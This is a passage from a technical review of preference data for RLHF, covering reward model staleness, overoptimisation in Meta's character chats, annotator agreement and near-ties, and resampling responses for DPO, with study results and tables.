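where π_old is the model that wrote the responses and π_now is the current policy. Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write count for more. A fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human annotators. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, two rounds of this reweighting raised the win rate over reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%.

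Much of that gain may have come not from the reward model but from another part of the method, which moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% after one round of reweighting and 71.7% after two. Computing the weights also requires the old generator's probabilities, which are rarely available for public datasets. Reweighting can't help with kinds of responses that are absent from the old pairs.

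A frozen reward can stay accurate when answers are either right or wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, then froze it and used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. The paper checked all 25,600 answers in each training run against an answer key that the reward had no access to. The average mismatch between predicted and actual correctness was 7.4 percentage points, about half that of a comparison judge built on the same model, and the gap between reward and truth stayed flat as the policy changed. This agrees with the earlier evidence that weak pairs transfer best where one standard of correctness applies to all models. It is weaker evidence on whether a reward for engaging conversation would last as long.

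### Across public datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one public dataset and tested them on others. They mainly studied training on labels from a weaker model, but also trained on the original labels for comparison. The table shows the original-label results for helpfulness, as accuracy in per cent, with Llama 3.1 8B before the slash and Qwen3 8B after it. "Anthropic Helpful" is the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF.

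| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful (2022) | 72.6 / 71.3 | 71.5 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 65.4 |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 64.7 / 63.0 | 77.3 / 77.4 | 71.3 / 69.7 |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | 61.0 / 58.4 | 73.5 / 71.9 | 79.3 / 79.2 |

On HelpSteer3, the reward models trained on Anthropic's 2022 data were 11.6 and 13.9 points less accurate than those trained on HelpSteer3 itself, even though the Anthropic training set is more than six times as large. Models trained on UltraFeedback, which dates from between the two, had intermediate accuracy.

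Reward models lose about as much accuracy when they are trained on newer data and tested on older data, so ageing alone does not seem to explain the losses. Models trained on HelpSteer3 were 11.7 and 12.9 points behind on Anthropic's pairs. If the problem were that weak responses hold less information than strong ones, the newer data should have transferred better than the older data did. Instead, accuracy fell with the distance between datasets, regardless of which was older.

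The three datasets differ in response length, prompts and annotation rules as well as date, and Le and colleagues say that their tests can't separate these factors. The average preferred response has 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful, the oldest dataset, 275 in UltraFeedback and 389 in HelpSteer3, the newest.

By the measure used for Meta's batches, the Anthropic-trained models retained 61% and 53% of the signal on HelpSteer3. That is more than any of Meta's reward models retained on the next batch, even though the gap was years instead of weeks. The age of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how stale it is. General helpfulness is probably a steadier target than what makes a chat with a fictional character engaging.

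Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that some of the loss is avoidable. Their 2-billion-parameter reward model scored 74.4% on Chatbot Arena votes when trained on UltraFeedback and 74.1% when trained on Arena votes. UltraFeedback supplied about fifteen times as many comparisons, which may have made up for its mismatch with the test votes.

Le and colleagues penalised reward models for drifting too far from the internal representations of the original language model. Their Qwen model, trained this way on Anthropic's prompts and responses with labels from a smaller model, scored 70.6% on HelpSteer3, compared with 65.4% for ordinary training on the human labels. Ordinary training may therefore overwrite some general knowledge that helps with newer responses. The Llama version showed no benefit, scoring 66.3% compared with 67.8% for ordinary training.

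### A reward model can also fail to match the policy

A reward model that scores well on fresh test pairs may still be a poor guide for training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.87 with results from using each model to choose the best of 16 responses to questions from other benchmarks.

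The results were different for reinforcement learning. The team used 17 of the reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT, which Geng and colleagues also used. Most of the reward models that matched the policy well raised its average benchmark score from 54.1 to about 60, whether they had scored 50 or 68 on RewardBench 2. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did much worse, and some of the highest scorers barely improved the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was a bad match even though it shares a base model with Tülu 3 and differs only in its later training.

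Results also dropped when a reward model was trained on a different set of prompts than the policy. The responses in that set differed too, so the prompts may not fully explain the drop.

This kind of mismatch can't explain Meta's table, because Meta built all of its reward models and policies on Llama 3.1. But it matters to anyone who replaces an old base model with a new one. Malik and colleagues recommend reusing the recipe of a good reward model instead of the trained model itself. That means training a new reward model from the new policy's starting point, even if the preference pairs stay the same.

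### Version 12

Meta also ran into trouble when training relied too heavily on a reward model. Before each release, it calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50–65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, which made it look like the biggest improvement so far.

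When Meta released version 12 to a random group of users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised it by 18.2%. Engagement breadth rose by only 0.05%. Version 12 had won only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's internal testers, which was a warning sign. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes the failure to overoptimisation.

Meta then adopted a rule to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It also began to treat a large difference between the user and internal win rates as a warning sign. The next three versions followed the rule, and engagement rose again. The evidence for these exact thresholds is thin because it comes from eight public releases and one clear failure. Meta also changed its annotation guidelines and data mix after version 12, which used far more emojis than most other versions, so the rule may not be the only reason engagement recovered.

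The rule limits how far the policy can move before people check the result, but it doesn't measure the reward model's accuracy on the new replies. The reward model can be inaccurate even when the win rate is low, and a high win rate can reflect real progress.

### Measuring staleness in one's own data

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that overoptimisation is hard to detect without labelled examples of the current policy's outputs. A developer that collects preference data in batches can get such examples cheaply and use them to build a table like Meta's.

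1. Set aside about 1,000 pairs from each new batch before training on the rest. Split the data by conversation, because several pairs from one chat share most of their text. In some of the held-out pairs, both responses should come from the current policy.
2. Have three people label every held-out pair, and record who wrote the responses, where the prompts came from and which guidelines applied.
3. Train one reward model for each date on all the data up to then, with the same base model and settings, and test every reward model on every held-out set.
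4. Look at the newest column. Compare the reward model that trained on the newest batch with the one before it, and calculate the share of signal retained.
5. Train one more reward model on the newest batch, but remove an equal number of older pairs. If it does as well as the full model, fresh data made the difference, and not simply more data.

Without the extra labels in step 2, an improvement in a reward model can go unnoticed. In one of Meta's experiments, three annotators judged every pair. Training raised the reward models' accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on the pairs where all three annotators agreed, but only from 59.01% to 59.02% when Meta scored the models against one randomly chosen label per pair.

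People agree most readily when one response is much better than the other, so unanimous pairs over-represent easy comparisons. It is therefore best to report accuracy on both the unanimous pairs and the full set, using the majority label for the full set.

A thousand pairs are enough to detect losses as large as Meta's. If two reward models disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.6 points, so a 12-point gap would stand out but a 3-point gap could be chance.

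The developer can also run part of the test before paying for a full batch, by measuring the current reward model's accuracy on the first thousand labelled pairs. If accuracy is close to its usual level, the old data probably still covers what the policy writes. If it is much lower, the new pairs may just be harder, and agreement among the three annotators gives a rough idea of how accurate a model could be on them.

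A fixed public benchmark can't replace the newest column, because it goes stale too. RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, was the standard test in 2024. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the leading reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

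## What does fresh human annotation restore, and why does it get harder?

New labels on the current policy's responses bring the reward model up to date, and in Anthropic's best-controlled test they also led to a better policy. Each label tends to provide less information as the policy improves, because its responses become harder to tell apart and its remaining mistakes harder to spot. Developers have tried several ways to get more out of human annotators, but few experiments have tested these methods in isolation.

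### The collection cycle

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the following cycle roughly once a week for about five weeks:

1. Put the latest policy into the chat interface where crowdworkers compare responses.
2. Add the new comparisons to the old ones.
3. Train a new reward model on the combined data.
4. Train a new policy with that reward model, then go back to step 1.

Anthropic wanted more data on the highest-quality responses, where the reward model was least reliable because it had seen few examples. A policy trained to score highly produces responses in that range. But reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, so annotators have less to choose between. Anthropic partly solved this by deploying several versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

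The cycle refreshes prompts as well as responses. Anthropic's reward model overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the later policies, and much of the error came from scoring those policies on a fixed set of prompts. When the team scored the crowdworkers' own conversations instead, the predictions came much closer to their choices.

### Anthropic's equal-sized comparison

Crowdworkers preferred the policies from this cycle to earlier ones, but the newer policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness with identical settings and equal amounts of preference data:

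- The first used about 44,000 "base" comparisons, all between responses from the lightly adapted language model that Anthropic started with.
- The second used about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the same base data, online data from the weekly cycle, and rejection sampling, another name for best-of-n sampling, here usually with 16 responses from the starting model.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit didn't come from having more data. More data of the same kind would probably have helped little anyway. In the curve the team fitted to its helpfulness data, doubling the number of comparisons raises a reward model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

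The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the online responses, because the mixture also contained rejection-sampling data. Each policy was also trained on prompts from its own dataset, and the crowdworkers had probably improved by the time they labelled the newer pairs. So the result is best read as evidence for refreshing the whole dataset.

Newer pairs remained harder to judge than old ones even after the reward model trained on fresh data. Anthropic's final reward model, which had trained on all three kinds of data, scored 74% on held-out base pairs, 70% on rejection-sampling pairs and 67% on online pairs. Its lead over random guessing was nearly 30% smaller on online pairs than on base pairs.

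Bai and colleagues give three reasons why accuracy falls when both responses are good. Judging sophisticated responses takes more ability, the training data contain fewer of them, and the two responses in a pair tend to be closer in quality. Fresh annotation can fix the shortage of examples, but it doesn't solve the other two problems.

### Near-ties in Llama 2

Meta ran a much larger version of the cycle for its Llama 2 chat models. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 14 weekly batches of comparisons, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last and totalled 1.4 million. Meta collected new data with the latest model before each round of tuning because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't trained on the new model's responses.

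Annotators also rated how much better the preferred response was. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the improving models, which increasingly gave annotators two equally good responses. Meta also asked for harder prompts over time, and the average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens, which may also have made the comparisons harder.

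The table shows how often Meta's two reward models picked the response that annotators preferred. Meta tested the safety model on safety data and the helpfulness model on helpfulness data.

| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Accuracy on safety pairs | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
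| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

A rise in near-ties therefore lowers a reward model's average accuracy even if its accuracy on each kind of pair stays the same. If a fifth of the helpfulness pairs moved from "better" to "negligibly better", average accuracy would fall by 2.6 points. This is another reason to compare an old reward model with a retrained one on the same new batch, rather than with its own past scores.

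The reward model's accuracy of 55.3% on close pairs is barely better than guessing, and means that it disagreed with nearly 45% of the labels. Model errors and labelling errors probably both contribute, since people also agree less on close comparisons. When three people rated the same pairs of responses to compare finished models, Meta's measure of agreement (where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and it was towards the low end when the two models won about equally often.

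### What a close pair is worth

The earlier Fisher information example shows how quickly labels lose value as responses become more alike. There, a new pair had two equally coherent responses, one of which was ahead by 0.5 on the finer points. The table shows what happens as this difference shrinks. The last column gives the number of pairs needed to estimate how much people care about the finer points, with the same precision as before.

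| Difference on the finer points | Chance that the better response wins | Information per label | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.049 | 510 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.015 | 1,700 |
| 0.125 | 56% | 0.004 | 6,500 |

Each time the difference halves, the developer needs between three and four times as many labels. But even the closest of these pairs is more useful than an old pair in which one response is incoherent, because the old data needed 33,000 pairs to reach the same precision, about five times as many. In this example, a developer would do better to pay for difficult new labels than to rely on easy old ones, although real annotators may be less reliable on close pairs than the formula assumes.

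Developers can also make the two responses more different so that the pairs are easier to judge. Meta sampled them from two variants of Llama 2 and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. However, a more unusual variant may write responses that the main policy never would, which makes the pairs less on-policy.

Developers can also discard near-ties. Anthropic dropped comparisons with the weakest preference rating. Meta applied a stricter rule to Llama 3, keeping only pairs rated "better" or "significantly better" for both reward modelling and DPO (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). If the share of near-ties keeps rising, such a rule will discard more and more of the labels the developer has paid for.

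It may also discard some useful pairs. Little is lost when two responses are tied because they are nearly identical, but they can also be tied because their differences cancel out, such as when one is more accurate and the other is easier to follow. Pairs of this second kind show how people weigh one quality against another, and the Fisher formula ranks them among the most informative. An annotator's rating of "slightly better" doesn't distinguish the two cases.

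### How much old data to keep

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds and collected new annotations in each. It trained the reward models on all the preference data available at the time, but for DPO it mainly used the latest batches, whose responses came from the best models of the previous rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that recent data more closely match the policy being trained.

This division fits how the two methods learn. A reward model can apply what it learns from an old pair to a new response, and Meta's character-chat reward models kept nearly all of their accuracy on old batches when trained on old and new data together. DPO trains directly on the recorded responses, so old responses are more likely to waste training steps.

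Discarding too much old data can also cause a policy to lose skills. The third version of Llama 2 learned only from the best samples of the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues then added the best samples from all earlier versions. They say this fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared such choices in a simulation. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators, labelling responses to 1,000 prompts per round. In each of four rounds, the researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model and used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

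They varied three parts of the cycle:

- **Preference data:** Training each reward model on all the data so far gave the best results. Using only the newest data did worse, and so did a mixed sample of the same size, although the mixed sample was slightly better than the newest data alone.
- **Reward models:** Averaging the reward models from all rounds, either their scores or their weights, was no better overall than using the latest one. Combining scores helped more when the reward models had 160 million parameters.
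- **Starting point for the policy:** Restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round carried its errors with them. When they had overoptimised in the first two rounds, they didn't recover in the third or fourth.

By the fourth round, the full dataset had about four times as many comparisons as the newest batch alone. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learn little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so the extra volume may explain much of the advantage of keeping all the data. The mixed sample is a fairer test of whether old data are useful in themselves, and it suggests a small benefit.

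Repeating the cycle helped a lot when the policy moved far from its starting point. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the gold scores of first-round policies turned negative, while those of fourth-round policies stayed positive however the team combined the data. But the gains faded after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four with every method.

Fatigue and missed factual errors didn't affect the gold model's labels. Returns from fresh labels can therefore diminish even when labelling doesn't get harder, and they may diminish sooner with human annotators.

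### Do people judge worse as the policy improves?

In a 2024 experiment at Apple, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared human labels with computed ones throughout training. They taught simulated two-legged figures to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, fifty people judged each of 200 pairs of short videos, and the majority decided the label. For comparison, the team trained other figures on labels from a hand-written formula that scores the movement.

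The two kinds of labels worked about equally well until the last round of labelling, which came after 190,000 of the 500,000 training steps. The figures then continued to train without new labels, and those trained on human judgements fell behind. Over this later period, their average scores for standing, walking and running were 61%, 80% and 53% of the score of a figure trained directly on the formula, compared with 96%, 91% and 60% for figures trained on the computed labels.

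Agreement between participants in Metcalf and colleagues' study rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team suggests that choosing became easier, perhaps because later pairs more often contained one clearly better movement. Both the rise and this explanation count against the paper's conclusion that people find it harder to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target.

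The scoring also favoured the computed labels, because the same formula produced those labels and measured success. People may have had a slightly different idea of good walking. In one example, a figure meant to learn walking from human labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once.

These results are compatible with the rise in near-ties in Llama 2. The simulated figures began by moving almost at random, and it is hard to say which of two flailing figures walks better. Language models, by contrast, already write recognisable answers before any preference training. Agreement may therefore be low when both attempts are hopeless, rise as one becomes visibly better, and fall again when both are good. This is only a plausible explanation, because simulated walkers and chatbots are very different.

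There is better evidence that annotators miss certain kinds of mistakes. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred responses with broken web links. The reward model trained on their choices had a similar weakness. In one test written by Anthropic's researchers, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits it doesn't know. In the other, it gives a confident explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model strongly preferred the wrong explanation.

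Such mistakes matter more as models improve, because fluency and organisation no longer set responses apart and accuracy accounts for more of the difference between them. Annotators may also be judging work they couldn't easily produce themselves. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred the responses of Anthropic's best 2022 policy to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers warn against reading too much into this result.

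### Specialist annotators

The usual response to harder comparisons is to hire people who know the subject. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA required annotators to have relevant degrees for science and mathematics, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Annotators could search the internet to check facts and had to justify each choice in one or two sentences.

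The resulting reward models were better than earlier ones. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can spot errors without being misled by style, the best of the new models that output only a score reached 82.4% after training on just the 8,063 multilingual pairs. The same base model scored 77.3% when trained on the team's previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, which is slightly larger. HelpSteer3 reward models that write a critique before giving a score reached 84.2%, or 85.5% when the team averaged 32 scores per response. However, the multilingual pairs also had different prompts and responses from the older dataset, so the annotators may not account for all of the improvement.

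A reward model trained on 4,918 science and mathematics pairs from HelpSteer3 scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 77.1% for one trained on 18,638 general pairs from the same dataset. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the first model scored 68.9% and the second 69.7%. Each specialist pair may therefore be more useful than a general one, but the prompts differed as well as the annotators. A cleaner test would give the same pairs to specialists and generalists and train one reward model on each set of labels.

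Expertise also can't make up for guidelines that ask annotators to judge something other than what the benchmark tests. The reward model trained only on code pairs scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, close to chance. NVIDIA had asked its annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark counts only correctness. Wang and colleagues suggest this mismatch explains the poor score.

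Wang and colleagues noted in May 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest models. *CharacterFlywheel*, published in 2026, describes Meta continuing to collect human comparisons for its character chats. This suggests that developers still find human judgements worth paying for, but we can't tell from hiring alone how much of the work consists of preference pairs or how much it improves the models.

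### Finer ratings

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response costs little extra and gives developers more to work with. Meta used the ratings in training Llama 2's helpfulness reward model by changing the loss to

−log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) − m )

where the margin m is larger for pairs that annotators found easier to separate. The reward model therefore has to give clearly better responses a bigger lead. With the larger of two sets of margins, accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy on the closest pairs slipped from 54.5% to 54.3%. Across all pairs, it rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%. The ratings helped most where the reward model was already doing well.

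The strength of annotators' preferences also only slightly predicts whether another annotator will agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 by hiding one annotator's judgement and predicting it from the others. The hidden annotator agreed with the others 3.65 percentage points more often when their preferences were strong than when they were weak. The effect is real but small for a scale that runs from "slightly better" to "much better". NVIDIA had already removed the pairs with the largest disagreements, which may have hidden some of the difference.

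Different groups of annotators may also use the same rating scale differently. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI most often chose "better", while those from Translated, who handled the multilingual pairs, most often chose ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A developer who changes suppliers between batches could mistake this difference for a change in the policy.

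### More reviewers per pair

Asking several people about each pair reduces random error, but it helps least where labels are least reliable. Suppose annotators make independent mistakes. If each picks the better response 75% of the time, the majority of three will be right 84% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, the majority of three will be right 65% of the time, and reaching 90% takes about forty people.

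Extra training labels are often more useful on new pairs than on pairs that already have one. A reward model averages over thousands of labels, so it can learn the general pattern even when many of them are wrong. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from their labels. Several labels per pair are more valuable in a test set, where each error directly affects the measurement.

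Published agreement figures can make preference data look more reliable than it is. NVIDIA reported agreement of 0.89 for HelpSteer3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the team calculated this after keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and removing pairs on which even those three disagreed widely. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that the same kind of filtering raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843, and that also excluding ties raised it to 0.878.

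Some of that increase is automatic. If five people each tossed a coin to choose between two responses, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement. Annotators agree much less in unfiltered data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found agreement of 0.268 in MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per pair, and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, which used separate ratings of each response.

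Filtering may still remove careless labels, but high agreement isn't a reliable sign of a useful pair. Using labels from their first round, Metcalf and colleagues compared training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement to training on 100 random pairs. The high-agreement pairs made the simulated figures worse at standing (55% of the target score against 66%) and walking (56% against 87%), and slightly better at running. The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks. So very noisy labels do harm, but the easiest pairs can leave out things the policy needs to learn.

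Annotators can also disagree because they want different things. If half of users want a short answer and half want a detailed one, another hundred annotators will only measure the split more precisely. And if all the annotators overlook the same broken link, adding more who also miss it makes the wrong label look more certain.

### Help from AI

AI assistance could address these shared mistakes by checking facts, running code or pointing out weaknesses before a person decides. Meta used models to help Llama 3's annotators in a more limited way. After choosing the better response, an annotator could edit it or ask the model to revise it based on feedback, which gave some prompts a third response ranked above the other two. For tasks that involved tools such as a search engine, Meta said it sped up annotation by first training the model on synthetic examples, so that annotators had less to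 correct.

Annotators can edit a response to record improvements that neither original response contained. This is useful when both responses share a flaw, which a choice between them would not reveal. But like Amazon's corrected translations, the edits become outdated once a new policy produces something better.

NVIDIA took the opposite approach and banned its annotators from using language models. Annotators who rely too heavily on a model's opinion may reproduce its judgement, in which case the developer is paying people for labels that are effectively synthetic. A model's fluent but mistaken criticism could also persuade annotators to reject a good response.

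Developers could use response pairs with known answers to measure whether assistance helps annotators. RM-Bench built such pairs by inserting errors as small as a single word into good responses from GPT-4o and having people verify the results. A developer could do the same with responses from its latest policy and ask annotators to judge the pairs with and without assistance. Some of the assistant's advice should be deliberately wrong, to show whether annotators catch its mistakes or merely follow it.

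## Does it help to regenerate the responses and let a reward model label them?

Regenerating responses helps a lot when the policy is already fairly capable, even if an unchanged reward model supplies all the labels. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter model improved about twice as much when they kept resampling its responses during training as when every response came from the starting model. Weaker models sometimes learn more from other models' old responses. Regeneration also leaves the reward model stale, because that model learned from older responses too.

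### The procedure

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe the usual recipe, which needs no new human labels:

1. Take the prompts from an existing preference dataset and set aside its responses and labels.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy. Five is common.
3. Score every response with an existing reward model.
4. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
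5. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO.
6. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

This method replaces the old responses and labels but keeps the prompts, so it doesn't fix stale prompts. A developer with more recent prompts can use those instead.

Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses makes the labels more reliable, because the reward model is less likely to put two responses in the wrong order when their scores are far apart. If its scores for one prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, two random responses differ by about 1.1σ on average, while the best and worst of five differ by about 2.3σ.

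### More samples help only with the right pairing

Xiao and colleagues tested whether drawing more responses per prompt helps. They drew between 5 and 200 from two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. When they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, extra samples brought no steady improvement, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards longer answers.

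Xiao and colleagues then drew 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations either side of it. They trained all four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results came from rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean rather than the lowest-scoring one. Pairing it with the response two standard deviations above the mean gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than the usual method. Pairs whose scores were too close did much worse. Choosing the response two standard deviations above the mean over the one at one standard deviation above gave only 34.6%.

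Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one also produced the lowest training loss, which the team interprets as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses probably has an obvious fault, and a policy can learn to avoid that fault without learning much about quality.

The final recipe uses the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. On a bell curve, the worst of five is on average about 1.2σ below the mean, so it only roughly approximates the response at 2σ below, but it avoids the extremes. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% with this recipe, compared with 42.0% when the highest-scoring sample was paired with the lowest.

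However, an earlier team had reported 48.2% for the same model with five samples. The benefit of more sampling may be small because, on a bell curve, the best of five responses is about 1.2σ above the mean and the best of 200 is about 2.7σ above it. Forty times as much sampling only slightly more than doubles the distance. Five samples are a sensible default unless sampling takes very little compute.

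### How often to resample

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they replaced the model that writes the responses with the latest policy. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used 1,000 prompts from WildChat. A fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored all the responses. For DPO, they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one.

In the "offline" run, the starting model generated all the responses. In the other DPO runs, the team updated the model that generated the responses every ten training steps, every five, or every step. They also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of responses to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely.

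The table shows the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, judged by GPT-4-1106, and the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, judged by GPT-4o. The last column shows Math500 accuracy for a separate set of runs, which trained on maths problems and used an answer checker instead of the reward model.

| Source of the responses | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
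| DPO, starting model only | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | unstable | unstable | 58.9 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 | not tested |
| DPO, updated every step | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, updated every step | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

On AlpacaEval, DPO gained 25.9 points with responses from the starting model and 55.8 with responses from the latest policy. Both runs used the same prompts and reward model, so the extra roughly 30 points can't come from newer labelling standards or a better labeller. Fresh responses can therefore improve results without fresh human judgement. In maths, the policy also learned less from the starting model's pairs, even though the answer checker made the labels almost perfectly reliable.

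The policy's own starting version wrote the offline pairs, so they were current when training began, but they lost value within a single run of 1,500 steps. That run went through the 1,000 prompts about 48 times. If the offline run reused the same pairs on every pass, some of its disadvantage may come from repetition rather than age.

How often responses need to be resampled seems to depend on the task. On AlpacaEval, updating every ten steps achieved 97% of the gain from updating every step, and the remaining difference of 1.5 points is about the size of the statistical error. On Arena-Hard, updating every ten steps achieved only about two-fifths of the extra gain over offline training, while updating every five achieved nearly all of it. On maths, updating every hundred steps was enough. A developer would do well to test two or three intervals.

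Less frequent updates make it possible to generate the policy's responses to all the prompts in an interval in parallel while training continues. But with the team's settings, an interval of 100 steps, or about three passes through the data, made training on chat prompts too unstable to use.

Resampling also caused problems. On chat prompts, responses grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias towards length. To compensate, the team used length-adjusted scores to choose which version of each policy to keep. On maths, the policy's choice of next word became much less varied as training went on. That could eventually make regeneration less useful, because the policy would learn little from comparing the best and worst of several near-identical responses.

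### When old responses teach more

Lanchantin and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compares on-policy and off-policy pairs on less polished models as well. Its off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, and all its labels came from PairRM, a small ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters.

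Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 24.6%. It gained 3.1 points from training on UltraFeedback's responses and 9.5 from training on its own. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model with no earlier preference training, started at 8.1% and gained more from UltraFeedback's responses (12.7 points) than from its own (5.6). Phi-2, a smaller model, gained 0.2 points from UltraFeedback's responses and lost 1.6 with its own.

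The paper explains this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, called preference injection, the policy rarely writes a good response, so the reward model has few good samples to choose from, and the policy needs varied examples that show what people like. In the second, called preference fine-tuning, the policy can already write good responses and benefits more from high-quality pairs close to its best responses.

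Zephyr is a good test because it seems to move from one stage to the other. The researchers trained it for one round on UltraFeedback and then compared the same options again. They also added a third set of pairs, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are off-policy for Zephyr but less varied and of higher quality than UltraFeedback's.

| Who wrote the responses | Zephyr's gain in the first round | Zephyr's gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
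|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's 17 models | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama's responses helped no more than Zephyr's own, although a GPT-4 judge preferred them to UltraFeedback's chosen responses 58.8% of the time. Variety is a plausible explanation for UltraFeedback's lead, since neither quality nor closeness to the policy explains it. In the second round, the order reversed and Zephyr's own responses beat Llama's by 4 points, which suggests that on-policy pairs help for reasons beyond high quality.

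The evidence for variety is weaker than the evidence for the reversal. The researchers measured variety by the gap between the policy's probabilities for the two responses in a pair during training. DPO widens this gap, so the measure partly reflects learning. UltraFeedback also pairs responses from different models, while each of the other sets takes both responses from one model. It may have helped Zephyr because its pairs contained bigger contrasts, which would fit the earlier finding that coarse differences are most useful to a model with coarse faults. Reusing the same pairs probably explains some of UltraFeedback's poor results in the second round.

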